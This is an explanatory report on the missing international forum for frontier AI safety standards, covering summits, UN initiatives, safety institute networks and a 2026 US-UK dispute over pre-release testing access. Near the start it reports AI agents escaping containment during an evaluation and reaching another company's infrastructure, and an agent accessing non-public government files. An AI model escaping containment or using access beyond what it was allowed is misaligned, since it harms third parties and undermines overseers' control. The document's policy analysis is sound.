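# Multilateral cooperation on AI safety and the missing standing forum for safety standards

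## What is a standing forum for AI safety standards?

A standing forum for artificial intelligence (AI) safety standards would be a permanent international body where governments agree on safeguards for the most capable AI systems and check that developers follow them. Governments already discuss AI safety at summits, in the United Nations, among allies, in technical committees and in bilateral talks. As of early December 2026, none of these venues has become such a body with wide acceptance among states.

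AI safety standards are an international concern because failures cross borders. *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*, published by Biometric Update, describes two cases from 2026. In July, AI agents (programs that use tools and networks to carry out tasks on their own) escaped containment during an OpenAI evaluation and reached the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September, the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, confirmed that an OpenAI agent had accessed non-public files on the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. A government review later found that the agent had accessed no sensitive personal data. Both incidents happened during testing, before any customer had the system, so the way an American company ran its own tests became a problem for the Australian government.

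### Frontier AI, safeguards and standards

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. The term is relative, so a system stops being frontier AI once better ones exist, even if it is no less dangerous. Markus Anderljung and colleagues proposed a definition based on danger instead in 2023, and *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) adopts it: "highly capable foundation models that could exhibit sufficiently dangerous capabilities". A foundation model is a large model that developers train on broad data and adapt to many uses. One way to decide what counts as sufficiently dangerous is to set a capability threshold, which is a defined level of dangerous ability, in cyberattack for instance, at which extra safeguards or consultations begin.

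A safeguard is any measure that lowers the risk from an AI system, such as testing before release, containment during tests or limits on access. Companies already have their own safeguards. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber and Anthropic's Project Glasswing, for example, open advanced capabilities only to users whose identity the company has verified, and the company can withdraw access later. Each company decides for itself who qualifies as a trusted user and when to suspend one, as Biometric Update points out. A safety standard is an agreed, written statement of what a safeguard must achieve or how to test it. It would give companies common rules for these decisions, and it is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it.

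In June 2026, the US government directed Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, after concern about a reported way around their safeguards. Anthropic could not verify its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone for 18 days. With an agreed standard for identity checks, both sides would have known beforehand what kind of check to have ready, though the order might still have been issued.

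### Multilateral, minilateral, bilateral

Cooperation is multilateral when it takes place among many states and is in principle open to all. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, starts from John Ruggie's classic definition of multilateralism as the coordination of relations among three or more states according to "generalized" principles, meaning rules of conduct for a whole class of actions. The Group of Seven (G7), a club of rich democracies, has enough members to meet this definition, but Natorski also cites Vincent Pouliot, who treats inclusiveness as part of multilateral practice and distinguishes it from minilateral cooperation among a chosen few. Bilateral cooperation involves two states. For example, the United States and China are reportedly working on an emergency mechanism for AI, according to an October 2026 essay in IPS Journal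 by a former official of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy economies. Membership determines how far a standard reaches, because a group's agreement puts no duty on a frontier developer working in a state outside the group.

### From principle to treaty

Four kinds of text are easy to confuse in this field, and testing before release shows how they differ.

A principle states an aim. The Atlantic Council's *Want AI you can trust?* observes that AI governance has become "remarkably good at producing principles", and lists the Bletchley Declaration and the G7's code of conduct among recent texts. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which leaders signed and the President of the Republic of Finland published on 21 September, includes the principle that AI must remain under human direction, oversight and control. It also calls for mandatory testing before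 deployment, with independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks. However, it does not specify which tests a developer should run, on which version of the model, or what result should delay the release.

A standard would supply those details. For example, a hypothetical standard could require a developer to give an outside evaluator the model thirty days before release, with the filters that block dangerous requests switched off. The evaluator would run an agreed set of tasks in cyberattack and biology. If the model completed more than an agreed share of them, the developer would have to restrict access until stronger safeguards had passed a second round of testing. Two evaluators in different countries could follow such a text and expect comparable results, which they could not expect from following a principle.

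The developer could still ignore the standard unless a large customer requires it by contract. At a summit in Barbados in November, the country's prime minister, Mia Mottley, proposed a similar condition for buying an AI system, that there be a power to switch it off, according to the Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit"*. A legislature can go further and make the standard law, with an authority to enforce it. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) calls legislation and regulation "hard law", and principles, standards, codes of conduct and certification "soft law". Hard law for frontier AI is patchy. Federico Fusco of Alfaisal University, whose comparison Biometric Update summarises, found binding duties under California law and the European Union's AI Act, but a voluntary process at the US federal level under Executive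 Order 14409.

A treaty binds states to one another. Under a treaty on testing, each government would promise the others to require the tests of every developer on its territory, and it might also promise to accept the results of tests done abroad, which is called mutual recognition. Brookings' *Network architecture for global AI policy* lists a binding AI treaty, a framework convention concluded in 2024 by the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with a wider membership than the EU. A framework convention typically sets general duties and leaves the detail to later texts and to national law. The September call is not a treaty. It creates neither a UN agency nor a compulsory testing regime, and its signatories named no thresholds, as the Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) noted.

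The four do not have to come in order. A parliament can require developers to test their systems before anyone has written a standard for doing so, but the duty stays vague until that standard exists. The power to write standards is therefore more important than it sounds.

### Six things an international body could do

Writing standards is one of six functions that an international body could perform.

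A standing forum could pool scientific evidence. Governments that disagree about what a model can do are unlikely to agree on how to restrain it. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, told the UN Security Council in September that "You cannot govern a technology you do not understand." Pooling evidence requires the least from states, since a panel of experts can work from published research without any power over companies. *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the UN General Assembly established such a panel, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025.

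Setting standards is harder because somebody must decide what they will be. At the same Security Council meeting, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked for common standards for measuring capabilities and assessing risks, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Experts can describe the options for a threshold, but choosing a number favours some developers over others, so governments will want a say.

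The body could also test systems, either itself or through national AI safety institutes, the government-backed organisations that test advanced AI and study its risks. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) contains a proposal for a common framework for evaluating frontier models, which would let several institutes use the same method. Whoever does the testing needs access to unreleased models, which are among a company's most valuable secrets.

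A fourth function is to receive incident reports. Yoshua Bengio, the AI scientist who co-chairs the UN panel, told the Council that states need a common definition of an AI incident and a shared way to report one. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* suggests that incidents could include the unauthorised removal of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), an autonomous cyberattack that causes harm, a failure of biological safeguards, or a significant loss of control. The reporting window would be about 72 hours. UN Secretary-General António Guterres wants governments to be more open about near misses too, so that countries can learn from each other's, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

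Verification means checking whether a developer submitted every model it should have, kept the containment it promised and reported its incidents, without relying on trust alone. It differs from testing, which shows what one model can do. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, included evaluation and verification systems in his proposals to the Council. Chatham House notes that international institutions lack enforcement power, so a body that caught a breach would probably have to hand the case back to governments.

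Finally, the body could convene states in an emergency. In February 2026 Altman said the world "urgently" needs something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, to respond quickly to changing circumstances. A commentary in Just Security supports the goal but warns that such a body would come too late without a fast way for states to join. It recommends a standing rapid-response network among existing safety institutes. The disagreement is partly about which function comes first, since a network that can act within days does not need the authority to write standards or inspect anyone.

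A 2023 survey by Maas and Villalobos, summarised by Natorski, mapped 47 proposals for international AI institutions and identified seven functions, among them joint research and the distribution of benefits and access. The six functions above leave out those two because neither is a safeguard, but they still matter politically. The leaders behind the September call asked for access to expertise and trusted evaluation in all regions, and a body would have trouble recruiting poorer states if it offered them only rules.

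### When is a forum standing?

To count as a standing forum rather than a series of meetings, a body needs four things: a written mandate that sets out its job, a defined membership of states, a secretariat of permanent staff who prepare decisions and follow them up, and a decision-making procedure that settles what happens when members disagree.

Older bodies show why mandate, membership and decision rules matter. The essay in IPS Journal notes that governments established the Financial Action Task Force in 1989 specifically to combat money laundering. According to the essay, the Basel Committee works because its members are banking supervisors with roughly the same responsibilities at home. AI has no equivalent because few countries have an AI ministry, and those ministries cannot investigate or sanction companies. Under the OECD's Anti-Bribery Convention, an independent technical body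 assesses each country, and members approve the assessment by consensus minus one, so the country under review cannot block it alone. An AI body that required full consensus would give every state a veto over findings about its own companies.

The Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety, which Guterres and Mottley hosted in Barbados on 23 November 2026, fails the tests. Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados* reported beforehand that the organisers planned no negotiated outcome. The closing declaration is a political appeal by the hosts. The September call also fails, because signing a statement does not create a secretariat or a vote. Thirty-two states and the European Commission had signed it by November, according to the same Head Topics report.

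### What exactly is missing

The venues that deal with AI are the AI summits, the United Nations and its agencies, groups of allies and like-minded states such as the G7, regional organisations, technical standards bodies, networks of AI safety institutes, and bilateral talks. Some of them are permanent, so the claim that a standing forum is missing has to be narrower than the claim that no standing body deals with AI.

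As of early December 2026, no permanent intergovernmental body widely accepted by states has both a mandate over frontier AI safeguards and the power to set standards for them.

Each part of that claim excludes a real body. The European Union has permanent institutions and binding rules on AI, but only European states can join. The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) comes closer to qualifying. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, reports that in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed the agreement to establish WAICO, which it describes as an independent intergovernmental organisation with a headquarters and founding members. RCC, an association of communications authorities from former Soviet states, lists WAICO's main functions as harmonising technical standards, interoperability and support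 for open-source software. Harmonising technical standards is standard-setting by governments, at least on paper, but the list does not include testing frontier models. The 29 signatories are also a small part of the UN's 193 member states. If WAICO adopted tests for frontier models and the other states where developers build them joined, the claim would become false.

The evidence that no standing forum exists is mostly indirect, though it comes from people who would know. In September, 22 leaders asked UN member states to "explore creating" an institution able to set standards, enable verification and convene states when systems cross capability thresholds. They would be unlikely to ask for this if they already belonged to such an institution. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reports that Guterres said in Bridgetown that protections remain fragmented.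 The leaders and Guterres are advocates, so they have a reason to exaggerate the gap. But the Berliner Zeitung, which has no such stake, found no evidence after the summit that the US or China had committed to anything there.

The framework that Guterres wants within a year might not create a standing forum either. His technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, has described it as a structure within which countries can build their own safety infrastructure, rather than a treaty or a regulation. States could adopt all of it and still have no common body that decides which tests a frontier model must pass before release.

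## What have the AI summits produced?

The best-known venue for talks between governments on frontier AI is a series of summits that Britain started in 2023. Four have taken place, and Switzerland is due to host the fifth in Geneva in 2027. None of the four created a standing forum, but they produced some government institutes, a scientific report and a set of company policies, all of which now depend on others to continue.

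| Summit | Main text | United States | China | What outlasted the meeting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, 1–2 November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration (28 countries and the EU) | signed | signed | British and American safety institutes; International AI Safety Report |
| Seoul, 21–22 May 2024 | Seoul Declaration (10 countries and the EU); Ministerial Statement (27 countries and the EU) | signed both | signed neither | Frontier AI Safety Commitments; network of safety institutes |
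| Paris, 10–11 February 2025 | Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable AI (about 60 countries) | refused | signed | Current AI, a foundation that funds open datasets and tools |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | New Delhi Declaration (more than 80 countries) | signed | signed | Company commitments on usage data and multilingual testing |

### Bletchley Park and the scientific report

Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, kept the first summit small. The guests at Bletchley Park came from 29 governments and a handful of AI companies, and included Kamala Harris, the US vice president, and Wu Zhaohui, China's vice-minister of science and technology. In the declaration, the signatories agreed to identify AI safety risks of shared concern and to build "respective risk-based policies", which left each government to write its own policy.

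Britain launched its AI Safety Institute on the second day, and the United States announced one of its own. The summit also led to the International AI Safety Report, which reviews the evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it creates and how developers can reduce them. Yoshua Bengio chairs the report, and staff at the British institute serve as its secretariat. Outside reviewers and an advisory panel of nominees from about 30 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN comment on the drafts, but the independent experts who write the report, more than 100 for the 2026 edition, decide what goes in. The first full edition came out on 29 January 2025, shortly before the Paris summit, and the second in February 2026, shortly before New Delhi.

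The report recommends no policies, so it mostly describes international coordination. According to the 2026 edition, most risk management for frontier AI is still voluntary, and only a few jurisdictions have begun to turn parts of it into law. The report gives governments common facts to argue from, but they still choose the thresholds. The arrangement for producing it is also fragile, because no treaty would oblige another country to provide the staff if Britain stopped.

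### Seoul and the company commitments

South Korea and Britain co-hosted the second summit six months later. The leaders' declaration called for governance frameworks that work across borders. The next day, the ministers went further and set out to agree on thresholds at which the risks from a frontier model would be severe without safeguards, for example because the model could help someone build a biological weapon or could evade human oversight. They wanted proposals ready for discussion before the summit in France.

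Ten countries and the EU also pledged to establish safety institutes and a network to link them, according to the European Policy Centre's *The Paris Summit*. Japan, South Korea, Singapore, France and Canada have since launched theirs, and the EU gave the job to its new AI Office. China attended the summit but made no such pledge.

The most concrete promises came from companies. Sixteen developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit explaining how it would assess severe risks, at what threshold it would consider a risk intolerable, and how it would stay below that threshold. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risk below the threshold. The European Policy Centre counts two Chinese companies among those that signed at the summit, including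 the country's largest provider of language models, so the commitments extended to China, unlike the governments' own texts.

In 2025, METR, a research organisation that evaluates frontier models, counted twelve of the twenty signatories with a published policy. That is a fair result for a voluntary promise with no penalty, and some of the twelve would probably not have written a policy without the deadline.

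However, the commitments let each company choose its own threshold, design its own tests and decide whether a model has passed. A company could keep its promise by setting a threshold so high that none of its models would reach it. Two companies could also test similar models and reach opposite conclusions while both following their policies. The shared thresholds that the ministers had in mind would have solved some of this by letting outsiders compare companies' policies.

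### From safety to action and impact

The first summit was called the AI Safety Summit, the third the AI Action Summit and the fourth the AI Impact Summit, and the texts the summits produced also changed.

Emmanuel Macron and the Indian prime minister, Narendra Modi, chaired the Paris meeting, which drew more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries. Its statement covers access to AI, the digital divide between rich and poor countries, market concentration, jobs and the environment. Safety appears in a list of qualities AI should have: "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy". The statement contains no thresholds. Like the texts of the earlier summits, it applies only to civil uses of AI, according to a note at the top of the version in Digital Watch's *AI Action Summit* (2025).

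The columnist Parmy Olson called the Paris statement vague and wrote that it does almost nothing to make AI safer. She noted that Macron had used the summit to announce €109 billion of investment and promote French technology. Dario Amodei called the summit a missed opportunity. eTrade for all was more favorable. Its analysis described the statement as the end of the "Bletchley AI safety narrative" but credited it with giving more weight to nearer risks, such as those to workers and consumers. Most of the countries in Paris have no frontier developer, so they reasonably cared more about jobs and access than about testing before release. The two aims are compatible in principle, but the statement covered jobs and access and contained little on safeguards for frontier models.

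The list of signatories on the website of the Prime Minister of Canada has 58 names, while Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit* counts 61 countries. Both report that the United States and Britain refused to sign.

The two governments gave different reasons for not signing. Britain complained that the text lacked "practical clarity" on global governance, as ITPro's *UK and US reject Paris AI summit agreement* reported, and that it did not deal with national security. In Silicon UK's *US, UK Refuse To Sign AI Declaration*, a government spokesperson says that Britain agreed with much of the declaration and points to the agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity that it signed at the same summit. The US vice president, JD Vance, warned that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry" and criticised cooperation with China. Taken at their word, Britain wanted a firmer text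 and the United States wanted less regulation, so a redraft that satisfied one would probably have made the other less willing to sign.

The New Delhi summit a year later was mostly about what AI could do for people. Macron opened his speech there with the story of a Mumbai street vendor who could not get a bank account ten years earlier and now accepts digital payments, according to Digital Watch's summary, *Keynote-HE Emmanuel Macron* (2026). Common Dreams' *Bucking 'Huge Consensus' at India Summit, Trump Admin Opposes Global AI Guardrails* (2026) quotes the Indian technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, as saying the day before the declaration that there was already "huge consensus". He said his government was just trying to maximise the number of signatories, and he hoped for more than 80. Michael Kratsios, the White House adviser, said at the same summit that "we totally reject global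 governance of AI".

India got the 80 signatories it wanted, including the United States. Kratsios had not changed his mind, but the declaration is voluntary and creates no body with authority over any country's developers, so his government could sign it without giving anything up. This is a predictable result of seeking as many signatures as possible, since organizers then have a reason to remove whatever the next country objects to.

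In New Delhi, companies also promised to share aggregated data on how people use AI and to test their models in more languages and cultural settings. These commitments are useful, particularly for countries whose languages developers tend to neglect, but they don't follow up on the frameworks that the companies promised in Seoul.

### What gets lost between hosts

The thresholds show how promises get lost between summits. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU said in May 2024 that they wanted proposals before the next summit. France, the next host, had its own plans for the meeting. The summits had no permanent staff to prepare the proposals, circulate drafts or put the item on the agenda, and no procedure required the French government to report on what had happened to the proposals. The item then dropped out of the text, and no government had to say it had changed its mind.

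Each host names the summit, sets the agenda, chooses most of the guests and leads the drafting. It has about a year to prepare and a few days of attention, and it wants to announce something of its own. A new declaration suits it better than a review of an old one, especially if the review would embarrass countries it has just invited. The companies' promises got slightly better follow-up because outside researchers decided to count the policies, though nobody had asked them to and they could have stopped at any time.

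Some summit participants have noticed the problem. Digital Watch's *Policymaker’s Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026) records a discussion in New Delhi where Gobind Singh Deo, a Malaysian minister, argued for institutions that continue discussing AI risks after the governments that began the discussion have left office. He added that standards also need enforcement to work in practice. Malaysia had used its turn as chair of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) to establish a regional AI safety network. Nicolas Miailhe, whose organisation AI Safety Connect hosted the discussion, wanted a faster pace. His group meets every six months, alternating between the AI summits and the UN General Assembly.

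A yearly meeting is slow for AI safety. When OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face's infrastructure in July 2026, the New Delhi summit had taken place five months earlier and the next one was not due until 2027. A permanent secretariat might not have prevented this, but it could have collected the facts and called the members together.

Defenders of the summits usually argue that their loose format brought rivals together. The argument has some merit. At Bletchley the United States and China signed the same text on AI risk, which they might well have refused to do if it had come with a budget, a voting rule and inspectors. The loose format also allowed Chinese companies to sign in Seoul when their government would not. A permanent body would first have to settle its membership, whereas a summit host can decide each year whom to invite.

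But this approach seems to have limited what the summits could agree on. In the table above, only the Bletchley and New Delhi declarations have both American and Chinese signatures. The first leaves policy to each government, and the second is compatible with rejecting global governance altogether. The Seoul ministers attempted something more specific, and China did not sign. The defence is therefore a good reason to have begun with summits, when getting both governments to acknowledge the risks was an achievement, but a weaker reason to have no secretariat three years later. A small office would need no power over anyone to keep a public list of what each signatory had promised and what it had done since. Rivals could probably accept that, though some might become more careful about what they signed.

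### The Paris call of November 2026

Macron returned to the subject outside the AI summit series in June 2026, when he hosted a lunch for leaders and AI executives at the G7 summit in Évian. Days earlier, the US order had cut foreign nationals off from Anthropic's newest models. KSAT's *French president urges US to share cutting-edge AI and democracies to cooperate* (2026) reports that Macron called the order "strictly nationalist" but thought it good that Washington recognised the danger of such models. Sam Altman said at the lunch that countries need an international forum to set globally accepted standards for testing, analyse capabilities and risks impartially, and give nations a place to cooperate. Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian developer Cohere, said afterwards that the consensus was "we need something".

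On 9 November 2026, Macron brought together about 50 participants, some in Paris and some by video, and the meeting ended with the signing of the Paris call for AI safety and security. This is separate from the call for control of frontier AI that Norway and Finland launched in September, which France did not sign at first, as the Hindustan Times noted. Unlike that call, the Paris call has companies as well as states among its signatories, and most of it concerns what they will do themselves.

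ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) lists commitments from a French presidency communiqué. Governments, developers and researchers will build a common framework for evaluating frontier models, drawing on the existing network of safety institutes. The evaluations will focus on cyberattacks, loss of control, and nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical risks. The signatories will also strengthen early warnings and serious incident reporting, and study whether to create a specific mechanism for international cooperation.

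Other duties depend on the signatory's role. Developers promise to disclose the known capabilities, limitations and risks of their systems, to let qualified independent experts evaluate them and to have a way to shut them down. Governments plan to open secure channels for whistleblowers and promise to clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including harm that crosses borders.

Much of this is as general as the earlier declarations, but one promise is easy to check. The signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of evaluations in a standard format and to collect them in a public repository. In a year's time, readers can check whether the repository exists and includes recent models. The other commitments are harder to check. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) points out that the communiqué contains no timetable or sanctions, and BetaKit's *Government of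 Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* found it unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments.

Six states signed on the day: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Sabah's *Ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri birleşti! Yapay zekaya karşı 3 kritik hamle* (2026) lists the ten companies as Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. Four civil society organisations also signed. Two weeks later, on the eve of the Bridgetown summit, the UN envoy Amandeep Singh Gill counted 17 states and 10 AI developers, according to Head Topics, so eleven more states had joined but apparently no more companies.

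The leaders of Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone and the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the meeting, but none of their countries was among the six initial signatories. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, supported closer exchanges on risk assessment and said that states could take different approaches to overseeing models. BetaKit reported at the launch that the Chinese government, Google and Meta had not signed. Google and Meta had both signed the companies' Seoul commitments in 2024, so on this measure the Paris call covers less of frontier AI development than those commitments did two and a half years earlier.

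The call also gives up the main advantage of the loose format, which is broad participation. China attended the Bletchley summit. In Évian, Macron had spoken of democracies working together and said they ultimately want to keep advanced AI away from authoritarian regimes. Even the EU, which has binding rules for frontier developers, had no official on the list of participants, and the news agency dpa-AFX asked in *ROUNDUP/KI-Risiken* whether Macron was bypassing the EU.

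Progress on the promises will again depend on who is hosting. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, offered the expertise of his country's AI Security Institute and said he would put AI at the forefront of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. The United States and China are both G20 members, so they would at least be included in the discussions.

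## What do allied governments do together?

Allied governments do most of their practical work on frontier AI between the summits. Their safety institutes run tests together, the G7 has a code of conduct for developers, and many of the same states have signed a Council of Europe treaty on AI. The institutes matter most for a future standing forum because they employ people who can test frontier models.

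### The network of safety institutes

The network that governments promised in Seoul became the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024. The founding members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. The US institute chaired the network. Germany and Italy had signed the Seoul text but were not founding members. Kenya, the only African member, had not signed it.

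The members are very different organisations. Japan's institute has about 23 staff, and Singapore's is part of a university. The EU's AI Office is a regulator that can demand documents from developers, evaluate their models and fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover. Australia announced its institute a year after joining. The US institute gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British budget, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a wider review of 24 countries, found most of them relatively well prepared in institutions and organisation but weaker in technical evaluation and verification.

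In December 2025 the members renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the British institute became its coordinator. The two largest partners had already dropped "safety" from their own names. Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and its American counterpart became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June. In October 2026 the American center changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

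The reason for the new name is probably partly political. The US Commerce Department wanted its renamed center to guard against foreign regulation of American technology, and a network for measurement looks less like a future regulator than a network for safety does. But a new name does not necessarily mean new work. When Britain renamed its institute, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, still warned Parliament in *Letter AI Security Institute* that risks could come from the models themselves as well as from people who misuse them. The network's new name also fits its members' earlier work fairly well, since they had worked on how to test a model but had not decided what result should stop a release.

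### Three joint tests

The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the first joint exercise for the San Francisco meeting. They tested Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model whose weights anyone can download, so they did not need a company's permission. The tests covered three areas, none of them especially dangerous: general academic knowledge, performance in several languages, and "closed-domain" hallucination, where a model that should answer only from a given text makes things up. The institutes wanted to find out whether they would get the same results when testing the same model.

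The institutes' scores did not always match. Small differences in method changed them, and so did the techniques that hosting companies use to run large models faster or more cheaply. Two institutes could therefore name the same model in their reports but have tested slightly different systems. A standard would have to specify the exact model version and settings as well as the questions.

Singapore led the second exercise, in February 2025, with Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya and South Korea. They tested two open-weight models in ten languages: Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts meant to get the models to breach privacy, help with violent or non-violent crime, infringe intellectual property or drop their safeguards. A language model and human reviewers both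 graded the answers, and comparing their grades showed where the language model made mistakes.

The strength of the safeguards and the reliability of the automatic grader both varied with the language and the type of harm. The participants concluded that translators should adapt prompts to the culture as well as the language, that testers should try out the grader's instructions before relying on them, and that human reviewers need clearer guidelines. If a safety standard required models to refuse a certain share of harmful requests, a model could meet it in English but not in Telugu, and an institute with a poor grader might not notice.

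The same nine members took part in the third exercise, in July 2025, which dealt with AI agents. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led on cybersecurity. The members tested both open and closed models on tasks from public benchmarks. Because testing agents was so new, they focused more on problems of method than on the scores.

A later British test shows why method matters. In April 2026 the AI Security Institute gave a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model a simulated 32-step network attack. The model became the first to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. If the model's true success rate is 30%, an institute that allowed one attempt would have a 70% chance of seeing it fail, and one that allowed three would still have about a 34% chance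 of seeing only failures. An institute with less money for computing might therefore declare a model harmless that a richer one had found dangerous.

The United States helped lead the first exercise but was not listed as a participant in the second or third. The network's members met again in San Diego in December 2025, and the British institute has published a summary of where they agree on evaluation and which questions remain open.

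These exercises were useful, and a standing forum would have to do much the same work before it could write a testing standard. But no developer's release depended on the results, and the participants did not have to agree on whether any model was safe enough.

### What the network cannot do

The network has no power over developers and no rule requiring them to take part in testing. Each institute gets access to models through its own arrangements, which are voluntary in most member countries. The American institute, for example, had testing agreements with Google, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI by May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

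The network also cannot oblige its members to act on a result. If the British institute found that a model could help build a biological weapon, it could warn the developer and other governments, but each of them would decide what to do. Even in Britain, the institute advises and does not regulate. When a member of parliament asked about statutory powers for the institute in July 2025, the technology minister, Clark, replied that existing regulators were best placed to oversee most AI systems at the point of use (*AI Security Institute*, 2025).

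The members also cannot speak for states outside the group, the most important of which is China. China has comparable organisations, including the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, whose researchers led the World Internet Conference review with a Cambridge academic. Researchers on both sides can exchange findings, but a test method that only the network has adopted is little guide to how a Chinese developer would test its next model.

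### The access dispute of 2026

In April 2024 the British and American institutes agreed to test advanced models jointly and share access to them, according to the AI Security Institute. For two years this seemed to work well enough. On 16 June 2026 a British minister told the House of Lords that the British institute was among a handful of organisations to receive Anthropic's newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, before their release (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

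An executive order that month provided for a voluntary preview of the most capable models for the US government, ahead of any other "trusted partner". RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* explains that a classified threshold determines which models the order covers. In August the White House decided that only participating companies, and not allies, would see the details of its framework for evaluating these models, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

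Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without first giving the British institute access. The Financial Times reported that this had never happened with a major model before. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote to a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had access. He added that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. At that point, withholding Mythos 5.1 could still be seen as a single company's decision.

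That became harder on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the British institute until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes a senior official's explanation, "Because they're American companies". The official also said that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, whose story Business Standard carried as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

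This was a request, although news reports often described it as a block, and British ministers never confirmed that the institute had lost access more widely. But three months earlier, the government that made the request had cut off Anthropic's foreign users at very short notice, so a company in that position would think hard before refusing.

The American argument supports a short head start. A model that is good at finding security holes could find them in American government systems, so it makes sense to fix those holes before more people can use the model. But if the American review lasts until the day of release, the British institute cannot test the model beforehand, and the model reaches the public with any weakness the institute might have found.

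The request also held back the British institute, which Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, said had more overall capacity than its American counterpart. He called the withholding of Mythos 5.1 a "worrying precedent." By November the American center had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press.

British critics drew different lessons. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, argued that an institute that relies on volunteers "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing compulsory. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute thought it "unserious" to base British AI strategy on the institute for more than two years, because the American government increasingly treats the country's lead in AI as a security asset. McBride's point weakens the case for Newton-Rex's remedy, because Britain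 could require a test before a model goes on sale there but could not easily make an American company send the model abroad if the American government objected. The developer could also release the model elsewhere first.

The EU has far stronger legal powers over developers than Britain, but its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing Mythos 5 in September after months of talks and still had no access to Mythos 5.1.

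The policy changed within three weeks. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its request, so American developers could again share models with the British institute before release. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) included no comment from the president's representatives, OpenAI or Anthropic. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* reports that the next day the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, credited the reversal to weeks of talks with the US government and the companies, including a gathering of developers that King Charles hosted at Dumfries House in Scotland.

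Narayan said that the institute was testing the latest models, "including Gemini 4 Argon". That is a Google model, and the reported request had concerned OpenAI and Anthropic, so his example does not show that access to their models had resumed, though it may well have. It is difficult for outsiders to tell because the government gives no running commentary on which models are being tested, as Narayan had told Parliament in January (Narayan 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*).

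In The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, the minister was confident about access to the latest generation of models but promised nothing beyond it. Asked whether the access would last, he said that anyone who relies on other people's technology has "to be clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

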